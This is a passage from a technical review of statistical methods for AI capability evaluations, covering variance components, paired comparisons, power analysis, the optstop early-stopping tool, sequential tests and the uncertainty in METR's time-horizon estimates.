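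Other tests show much more run-to-run noise. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, compared three rounds of runs by eight agents. An agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its score for the whole benchmark varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancelled out. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. The tasks were the same each time, so these figures exclude task-sampling variance.

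### Using the wrong error bar

NIST calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of questions generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report one number without specifying which they mean. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation between questions, and a repeat would use the same questions.

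A more serious mistake is to count every run as a separate task. Ten runs on each of 100 tasks then look like 1,000 independent results. In the GPT-5 example, this pooled calculation gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct values are 0.9 for the same tasks and 4.2 for new ones. Zhou and co-authors found errors of this kind in repeated tests of code-writing. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) reports that their pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

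Miller had warned against pooling, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) examined the consequences for agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks. The standard error was 7.3 points when they grouped the results by task and 2.5 points when they pooled them. The pooled error kept shrinking as they added runs, even though the tasks were the same 20.

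Lowering the temperature can make a repeated evaluation less precise. If an evaluator sets it to zero and every mixed task in the GPT-5 example becomes a certain success or a certain failure, the run-to-run variance falls to zero but Var[p] rises from 1/6 to 1/4. The standard error for new tasks then stays at 5.0 points however often the evaluator repeats the test, whereas ten runs at the normal temperature would have reduced it to 4.2. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this reason and because it can also shift the average score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this trade-off in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run-to-run noise (which Wang calls prediction noise) dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and task-sampling noise (data noise) at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

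### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Much of the task-sampling variance disappears when an evaluator compares two models on the same tasks. A suite that happens to contain too many hard tasks lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes less than either score does. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting the results task by task. For models A and B with K runs each:

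variance of the difference = (Var[p_A − p_B] + E[p_A(1 − p_A)]/K + E[p_B(1 − p_B)]/K) / N

What matters now is how much the models' success probabilities differ from each other across tasks. Suppose A behaves like GPT-5 in the worked example, and B does the same except that it solves the mixed tasks 60% of the time. B's true advantage is 3.3 points. The standard error of the measured advantage, for 100 tasks, is:

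| | 1 run per task | 10 runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each model on its own random set of tasks | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Both models on the same tasks, paired | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Only the paired comparison with ten runs would usually detect the advantage. Repeating the runs makes a paired comparison much more precise, because most of the noise left after pairing comes from the runs. It adds little precision to a single score when the goal is to generalise beyond the tasks tested.

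Wang also found, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, that noise from the runs typically exceeded noise from the tasks once the comparison was paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% need to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired test with one run each. Pairing alone lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

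Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training that had started from the same checkpoint. One scored higher throughout, but an unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

Pairing works less well when two models are good at different things. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) split the variation in results from nine agent benchmarks, with more than a thousand tasks, into components. On the scale of its statistical model, the standard deviation was 2.41 for overall task difficulty, 0.88 for difficulty specific to one model, and 1.03 for difficulty specific to one scaffold. Pairing removes the variance from overall difficulty, which is by far the largest part, but not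 the model-specific part. If the two models used different scaffolds, the scaffold-specific part also remains.

The method suits the relative capability assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which a developer clears a new model because it scores below an older one. The developer needs the older model's results for each task, from the same scaffold and budget, not just a published average. An evaluator can also use the same formula to work out in advance the smallest difference the test could detect.

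Pairing makes no difference to an evaluator who cares only about the fixed tasks, because the tasks then contribute no noise and the noise in A's runs is independent of the noise in B's. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST found pairs of models like this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

### Related tasks

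The variance formula assumes that tasks are independent draws, but evaluators often build several tasks from the same material. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. The evaluator doubles the sum of these products, divides it by the square of the number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average score. The standard error grows if the model tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together, because most of the products are then positive, but it barely changes if the results are unrelated, because the products roughly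 cancel.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Agent benchmarks also contain groups of related tasks. *NetConfArena* (2026) generates its network-configuration tasks from templates within subcategories, and templates and subcategories together accounted for a median of 37.5% of the variance in scores.

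Dangerous-capability suites can have the same problem, because a cyber range is expensive to build and evaluators have good reason to set several tasks on it. Suppose six of ten tasks depend on the same exploit, so a model solves either all six or none, while the other four are independent. If each task has a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 32 points, twice the 16 points for ten independent tasks. Miller's correction can't fix this in such a small suite, because five groups are too few to estimate how strongly results within a group are correlated.

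Confidence intervals are also less reliable for small suites. The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell-shaped distribution only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the rule with fewer than a few hundred data points, because it usually makes a score look more certain than it is. The GPT-5 example, with 100 tasks, is below that threshold. If a model fails every run on every task, the estimated standard error is zero, although the model's true success rate may well be above zero.

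### Intraclass correlation as a measure of stability

Several researchers condense the variance split into one number, the intraclass correlation (ICC), which medical researchers and psychologists use to check whether repeated measurements of the same person agree:

ICC = Var[p] / (Var[p] + E[p(1 − p)])

In the worked example, differences between tasks account for two thirds of the variance in GPT-5's single-run results. A share near 1 would mean that repeated runs of the same task nearly always give the same result.

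In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran each question 64 times, using GAIA, a test of general assistants with three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. Following medical practice, they called an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.50 poor. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.629. They concluded that GPT-4o's single-run results at that level are "essentially unreliable" and that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent.

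GPT-4o has the lower ICC on that level, but its score varies less between runs. The reported figures imply an average single-run variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. On the level's 26 questions, GPT-4o's score would typically move by about 4 points from one benchmark run to the next, and GPT-5's by about 6. GPT-4o's ICC is lower because it fails nearly every question, so its results differ little from one question to another. On FRAMES, by contrast, GPT-5 had both a lower ICC than GPT-4o with search (0.496 against 0.735) and a higher run-to-run variance.

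The ICC therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time has an ICC of zero, even though two of its runs agree on about 90% of tasks. This makes the ICC a poor fit for suites of very hard tasks, which are common in dangerous-capability testing. If a model fails every task, its results don't vary between tasks or between runs, so its ICC is undefined.

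Small numbers of runs distort the ICC upwards. With few runs, observed success rates differ between tasks partly by luck, and a naive calculation counts that luck as a difference in difficulty. Wang gives a correction. Write q for a task's observed success rate over K runs:

- run-to-run variance = the average over tasks of q(1 − q) × K/(K − 1)
- variance between tasks = the variance of q across tasks − (run-to-run variance)/K

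In a check on a mathematics benchmark with five runs per question, leaving out the correction made the task variance for paired comparisons wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Mustahsan and colleagues used uncorrected task averages. Their ICC for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.31 with 32. They interpret the decline as convergence and advise at least 32 runs for complex tasks, but the missing correction alone would produce a fall from about 0.48 to 0.35 to 0.31. With the correction, estimates from fewer runs would still be noisier, but they would not be too high on average.

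The term "ICC" is also ambiguous. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it for the share of variance that comes from differences between agent setups attempting the same task, and reports a value of 39.4%. A high ICC in this sense means the test separates the setups well.

A count of unstable tasks is easier to interpret. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) define the same ratio as Mustahsan and colleagues, and also sort the results of 108 professional tasks into pass, partial and fail. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed category over five runs, depending on the agent.

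### When the tasks are hand-picked

The bottom row of the GPT-5 table depends on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample, which is rarely true. Evaluators usually choose tasks in other ways, such as by convenience or expert judgement. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling to select their items. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and 27.0% did so in part. For cyberattacks or laboratory protocols, there is no list of all relevant tasks to sample from.

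This objection does not affect the run-to-run interval, which covers only the tasks in the suite and does not depend on how they were chosen. The wider interval, however, no longer has a clear meaning. It describes a population of tasks that resemble the chosen ones, which may differ from the tasks an attacker would attempt. For instance, if the evaluator kept only tasks that earlier models had failed, the score will be too low as an estimate for ordinary tasks, and the interval will be centred too low. More runs, or more tasks chosen in the same way, will not correct this. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge this limit on their framework. Jo and Wilson add that each question usually has a single wording, which its author also chose by hand, so the interval leaves out the effect of other wordings.

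Deliberate selection can also make the interval too wide. If an evaluator always makes a third of the tasks easy, a third medium and a third hard, any new suite with the same proportions will have nearly the same average difficulty. The formula doesn't account for these fixed proportions, so it allows for the possibility that the next suite might contain far more hard tasks. How much fixing the proportions reduces the variation between suites depends on how well people can predict which tasks will be hard for a model. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and the difficulty for the models.

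One response is to measure performance only on the fixed set of tasks, without generalising to a wider population. Ye argues that the fixed set is the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. This is defensible for a safety test when the evaluator is worried about the tasks themselves. If a model takes over a realistic copy of a power company's network, that is alarming even without a random sample of networks. Wang makes a similar point about mathematics, where solving one important open problem would be convincing on its own, but adds that such tasks are informative mainly when the model succeeds, and that failure, the expected result, reveals very little. A safety case based on failures has to generalise from the tasks in the suite to the ones an attacker would choose, so it depends on how the evaluator picked the tasks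 in the suite.

It is often unclear which kind of uncertainty published error bars cover. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes a label that Anthropic put on recent benchmark results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. Resampling within problems seems to capture only the noise from the runs, so the bars would suit predictions about a repeat of the same test but be too narrow for predictions about other tasks. The label also leaves unclear whether the bars show one standard error or a 95% interval, which is nearly twice as wide.

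## How many runs to make and when to stop

An evaluator can fix the number of runs in advance with a power analysis, or check the results as they arrive and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Researchers have tried both approaches mostly on coding, question-answering and writing benchmarks, so the figures for suites of ten tasks are again calculated rather than measured.

### Statistical power

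Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose an evaluator runs two systems on the same benchmark n times each, and the score of a single run has standard deviation σ. Each system's average score then has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has standard error σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator declares a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap scatters around the true difference, δ. It clears the bar 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84 standard errors above the bar, which means that δ must equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

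n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. In their SWE-bench Verified experiment, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median σ of 1.5 points. With that σ, the evaluator needs 2 × 2.80² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8 benchmark runs per system, rounded up to 9, to detect a 2-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 35.3, rounded up to 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The table shows the number of runs needed for the lowest, median and highest σ that they measured.

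| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula treats σ as known. An evaluator who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about 10 benchmark runs instead of 9. A single run per system is enough only if somebody has already measured σ.

These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. In a suite of ten tasks with the mix that METR reports for GPT-5 (a third always solved, a third never, and a third about half the time), σ is about 9 points. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes 14 benchmark runs per system, or 140 attempts, and detecting a 2-point difference takes more than 300 runs. Estimates for a single task are even less precise. Robotics researchers face the same problem, and *RoboLab* (2026), a robotics benchmark, reports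 a 95% interval of about ±30 points from ten trials of one task when the success rate is near 50%. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per system.

The conventional power of 80% means missing one real difference in five. That may be too many if a developer wants to clear a new model because it scores no higher than an older one. Raising the power to 95% takes 15 benchmark runs in the 2-point example instead of 9. "No significant difference" is reassuring only if the test could have detected a difference large enough to matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to choose the smallest difference that would change their decision before they see any results, and to report the smallest difference their test could detect. Calculating power afterwards from the observed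 difference is circular, since a small observed difference will always make the power look low.

Weak tests also exaggerate the differences they find. With one benchmark run per system and a σ of 1.5 points, the observed gap must exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true difference is 2 points, the gap is significant only about 16% of the time, and nearly every significant gap is at least double the true difference. Jarmak found that one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a single task. After three repetitions, the lead was 0.0035 and the advantage on that task had disappeared.

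The value of σ should come from a pilot with the same model, tasks and scaffold. Jarmak repeats a recommendation from reinforcement-learning research to make at least 20 pilot runs. For ten long tasks, that would be 200 attempts before the evaluation itself began, more than most evaluators of dangerous capabilities could make.

### Spending runs where results vary

Giving every task the same number of runs wastes many runs. In the GPT-5 example, all the run-to-run variance comes from the third of the tasks with mixed results. An evaluator who knew which tasks those were could give them nearly all the runs, about three times as many per task, and cut the variance to about a third without increasing the total number of runs.

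The best division, known as Neyman allocation, gives a task with success probability p runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single run. The evaluator doesn't know p, so they have to use some runs to estimate it. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small equal number of runs on every task and uses the results to allocate the rest. Relying only on each task's own early results works badly because a task with a 20% success rate, for example, fails three times in a row about half the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, so it gets almost no further runs. The paper's method avoids this by combining each task's results with evidence about the model from the other tasks.

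They tested the method on six open-weight Qwen models and 18 sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, with 1,024 answers to each problem. Knowing the success probabilities exactly would have cut the variance by about 60%. The method cut it by 12.8% with an average of eight runs per problem and by 33.6% with 64. At eight runs per problem, it was also faster to run every problem equally often and add more runs, because the method left computers idle waiting for the last early results. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) raises the general problem that imprecise early estimates can cancel the gain. Suites with only a few runs per task would benefit least from this approach.

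Pooling the runs can distort the score when some tasks have more runs than others, because those tasks then count for more. Shen and colleagues average within each task first and decide in advance how much weight the early runs get.

Neyman allocation minimises the error in the average score, which is not always what a safety evaluator needs. It gives a task with a 1% success rate only a fifth as many runs as a task with a 50% rate. If an attacker can retry hundreds of times, whether the success rate is 1% or zero may be the most important result in the suite.

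### How optstop works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, an open-source tool that determines during an evaluation whether to continue. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. Optstop plugs into Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, Inspect lets such a tool skip a run before it begins, passes it the score of each completed run, and logs every skipped run.

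The evaluator first sorts the runs into groups, usually one model on one set of tasks, and sets a precision target for each group. The tasks must come in random order, because if the easy ones came first, optstop might stop before reaching the hard ones.

For pass-or-fail tasks, optstop uses a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a spread of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and narrows it as results arrive. "Hierarchical" means that the model estimates each task's success probability and the overall pattern across tasks together. For task i:

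- log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = μ + τz_i
- successes on task i ~ Binomial(n_i, p_i)

The left side of the first line is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p_i is 50%. The typical log-odds across tasks is μ, the spread between tasks is τ, and z_i is the position of task i within that spread, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The second line treats the n_i runs of task i as independent attempts. The prior for μ is centred on 50% success, with about 95% of its probability between 5% and 95%.

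If the model fails one task in both of its two runs but solves most of the others, its estimated success rate on that task is low but well above zero, because two failures are weak evidence. After 50 failures in 50 runs, the estimate would depend mostly on that task's own results. This method, called partial pooling, lets optstop combine tasks with very different numbers of runs.

After each batch, optstop adds the new successes and failures and re-estimates μ, τ and every p_i, including those of tasks with no new runs. It does this by drawing thousands of combinations of values that fit both the prior and the results. It then averages the p_i in each combination. The narrowest range that contains 97% of these averages is the credible interval for the score. After each repetition, optstop uses a simpler calculation to determine whether a task needs more repetitions.

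The precision rule stops sampling for the grouping when the credible interval is narrower than the target width, which is 0.05 by default, or about ±2.5 points. The stability rule covers cases where the interval stays wide. It fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops sampling when the line is almost flat, since more runs would then add little. In practice, early stops come from the precision rule. At the default settings, none of the nine main test cases would have stopped under the stability rule. If neither rule is met, optstop makes all the planned runs.

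The precision rule can end testing too early when a model almost always fails, because a long series of failures produces a narrow interval near zero. A model with a 1% success rate fails 120 times in a row about 30% of the time. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than 0.01. It also makes the stability rule five times as strict.

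Pilditch tested this safeguard on 2,000 simulated runs with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, whereas with it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. However, the simulation switched the safeguard on at any estimate below 10%, while the default limit is 1%. Because 2.7% is above the default limit, optstop may stop before the safeguard applies if an evaluator keeps that setting.

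The choice of groupings also affects when sampling stops. If a grouping where the model succeeds 40% of the time includes one very hard task, the average can become precise enough to end sampling when the hard task has had only a few runs. Pilditch recommends grouping tasks by difficulty where performance varies. In a safety test, this would also keep the average from masking the result on a critical task.

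### What early stopping saved and lost

The main test used 200 tasks with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 planned runs, in nine settings. The settings combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and none was a long agentic task.

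Pilditch made all the planned runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so both scores came from the same data. Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The savings were largest for continuous scores, because each one carries more information than a pass or fail. On pass-or-fail tasks, optstop needed 318 trials for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which solved about 5% of hard mathematics problems, and 815 for GPT-4o, which solved about half of a set of science questions.

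The early scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 2.2 points at most. Pilditch also compared the results task by task and tested whether any shift was small enough to ignore. It was in six settings, but the test was inconclusive in the other three, including the two pass-or-fail settings with low and medium performance. A combined analysis of all nine put the average shift at 0.03 points. The evidence from individual settings is therefore weakest for the pass-or-fail format, which is common in tests of dangerous capabilities, but the shifts observed there were only about a point.

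Besides an accurate average, an evaluator may want to know how an attacker would do with five attempts (pass@5). The 318 trials amount to fewer than two per task, which is too few to estimate pass@5, so an evaluator who needs it has to set a minimum number of runs per task.

Stopping early saves fewer runs in smaller evaluations, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges. For ten tasks with the GPT-5 mix, an interval of ±2.5 points would take about 63 runs per task. An evaluation planned for ten runs per task would end long before reaching that precision, so optstop would probably save nothing. With a target of ±10 points, about four runs per task would be enough. AISI adds that avoiding even a few runs is worthwhile when each is long and expensive.

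### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking results along the way can bias the reported rate if the evaluator stops when the results look favorable. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, and a developer hopes for a low score. The developer stops if the first run fails, and otherwise makes a second run and reports the average of the two. The reported rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. It averages 37.5%, although every run was genuine and the true rate is 50%.

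Significance tests have the same weakness. A 5% test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the evaluator looks at the data once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each further look is another chance for a false alarm, and with unlimited looks one is certain to occur eventually. If two models are equally good and the evaluator tests for a difference after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 19%.

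A valid sequential rule sets a higher threshold that holds for all the looks together. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes one way to construct such a rule, which works like a series of bets. To test whether a model's success rate on a task is at most 10%, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on success before each run. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by 2.8 after a success and 0.8 after a failure. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and if the rate is lower, the stake tends to shrink.

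By a theorem called Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every run, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and conclude that the success rate is above 10%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Three successes in a row are enough, since 2.8³ is about 22. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same threshold, 1/α for an error rate of α.

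Showing that a model is weak takes many more runs. To reject a success rate of 10% or more, the evaluator can use a bet that multiplies the stake by 1.1 after a failure and by 0.1 after a success. The stake then reaches 20 only after 32 failures in a row.

An evaluator can run such a bet against every possible success rate and keep the rates it has not yet rejected. This produces a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that all contain the true rate with a stated probability, so the evaluator can stop at any of them. Each range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval for the same fixed number of runs, but sequential testing can still save runs when the difference is clear. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for robots that needed up to 32% fewer trials.

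optstop relies on a different argument. In Bayesian statistics, conclusions depend on the prior and the data but not on the reason for stopping, so looking early doesn't invalidate the credible interval. It also stops because the interval is narrow and not because the score is high or low, which removes the most obvious temptation. But intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so an early series of failures can still end the sampling too soon. The Bayesian argument also assumes that the model and its prior are right, and it does not limit false alarms in the way that a confidence sequence does. An evaluator who must guarantee an error rate should use the confidence sequence.

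### Missing tasks and short runs

Adaptive sampling saves repetitions, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on tasks outside the suite. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and attributed about 80% of the variance to the choice of questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used the same budget for new questions first and then for different wordings. The error of a plan with one wording and one run per question stopped falling once the plan had used every available question.

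The credible intervals in optstop can leave out the noise from the choice of tasks. Pilditch simulated tasks drawn from a larger population, with ten runs each, and found that intervals meant to contain the population's average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Leaving out the noise from the choice of tasks would explain most of this shortfall. The choice of tasks and the runs contributed equal amounts of variance in the simulation, so an interval that covered only the noise from the runs would contain the average about 82% of the time. Pilditch instead attributes the shortfall to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the average.

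Optstop does not make any run longer, either. AISI has found that evaluations with fixed token budgets systematically underestimate what agents can do, and reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Money saved on repetitions could pay for longer runs, but only if the evaluator chooses to spend it that way.

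## Estimates that rest on a few long tasks

METR's time horizon summarizes more than a thousand runs in one number, but for the strongest models that number depends heavily on a few of the longest tasks. METR tends to prioritize measurements that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, so the time horizon is closer to a dangerous-capability test than ordinary bug-fixing scores are.

### From task results to a time horizon

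Most of METR's 2026 figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

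The AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR's description of its procedure gives six runs per task, while its March 2026 analysis gives "typically 8", with some variation. METR does not tie either number to particular models or dates. The count apparently varies between tasks even for the same model. The March analysis lists success rates of 83% and 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on two tasks. These rates fit five successes in six runs and six in seven, but neither is possible with eight runs.

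METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of the human time rises. For a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

- horizon at rate p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)
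- 50% horizon = h
- 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimates h for Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

The fitted h and β are the values that make the model's observed passes and failures most likely. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families.

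The whole curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. One of the method's main authors at METR pointed out in January 2026 that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at very hard tasks. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap. The program draws task families at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the suite contains. It then draws tasks from those families and runs from those tasks in the same way, and fits a new curve. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which includes noise from both the runs and the choice of tasks.

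### Why the interval widens at the long end

In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval was wide again for the next generation of models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate of 12 hours literally because the suite has few very long tasks and the time people need for them is often only a guess.

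Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
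|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 3.4 |

The top three rows are January figures, which predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons somewhat. GPT-5's better-known horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes corresponds to the older suite of 170 tasks.

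The upper end of the interval moves much more than the lower end because of how the bootstrap resamples task families. With about 80 families, each one is missing from roughly 37% of the resamples. If a resample leaves out several long tasks that the model fails, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until well past the longest task. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, so no data constrain the curve beyond that point.

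The effect is larger when the slope is gentle. With a β of 0.6, raising the predicted success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% moves the horizon from 12 hours to about 24. Those ten percentage points are equivalent to about three of the 31 longest tasks.

Running each task more times would barely make the estimate more precise. Suppose a model's results on the five tasks of 16 hours or more split into thirds, as GPT-5's did on two-hour tasks. With six runs per task, its estimated success rate on tasks of that length would have a standard error of 19 percentage points. Unlimited runs would reduce this only to 18.

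In January, METR switched from Vivaria, its own system, which it had used for years, to Inspect, and ran the older suite again. Comparing the results gives a rough measurement of how much horizons move when the tasks stay the same.

| Model | Horizon on Vivaria | Horizon on Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
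| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

These changes reflect both run-to-run variance and the effect of new software and prompts. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on Inspect in a task-by-task comparison, so chance alone does not explain their changes. No model's horizon moved by more than about a third, but the published intervals for the same models typically extend by a factor of two or more in each direction, so most of the intervals' width must come from the choice of tasks.

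METR resamples separately for each model, so its published intervals do not show the extra precision of a paired comparison. Two models whose intervals overlap may still differ clearly when compared task by task. According to the January note at METR, however, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### How the analysis changes the answer

Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly included a penalty for steep slopes (regularisation) that slightly flattened every curve. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Later that month, METR published a check of other choices that could have affected the results.

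One weakness is the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, though models occasionally fail even those. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model achieves 90%, the failures are so unlikely under the curve that the fitting program flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. METR demonstrated this by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

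METR then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the results. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and others assumed no particular curve shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the methods, METR removed one family at a time, fitted the curve without it and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a common slope performed better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. For Opus 4.6, a common slope gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours and 20 minutes. That is arguably a better estimate than the published 12 hours, although both lie well inside the interval.

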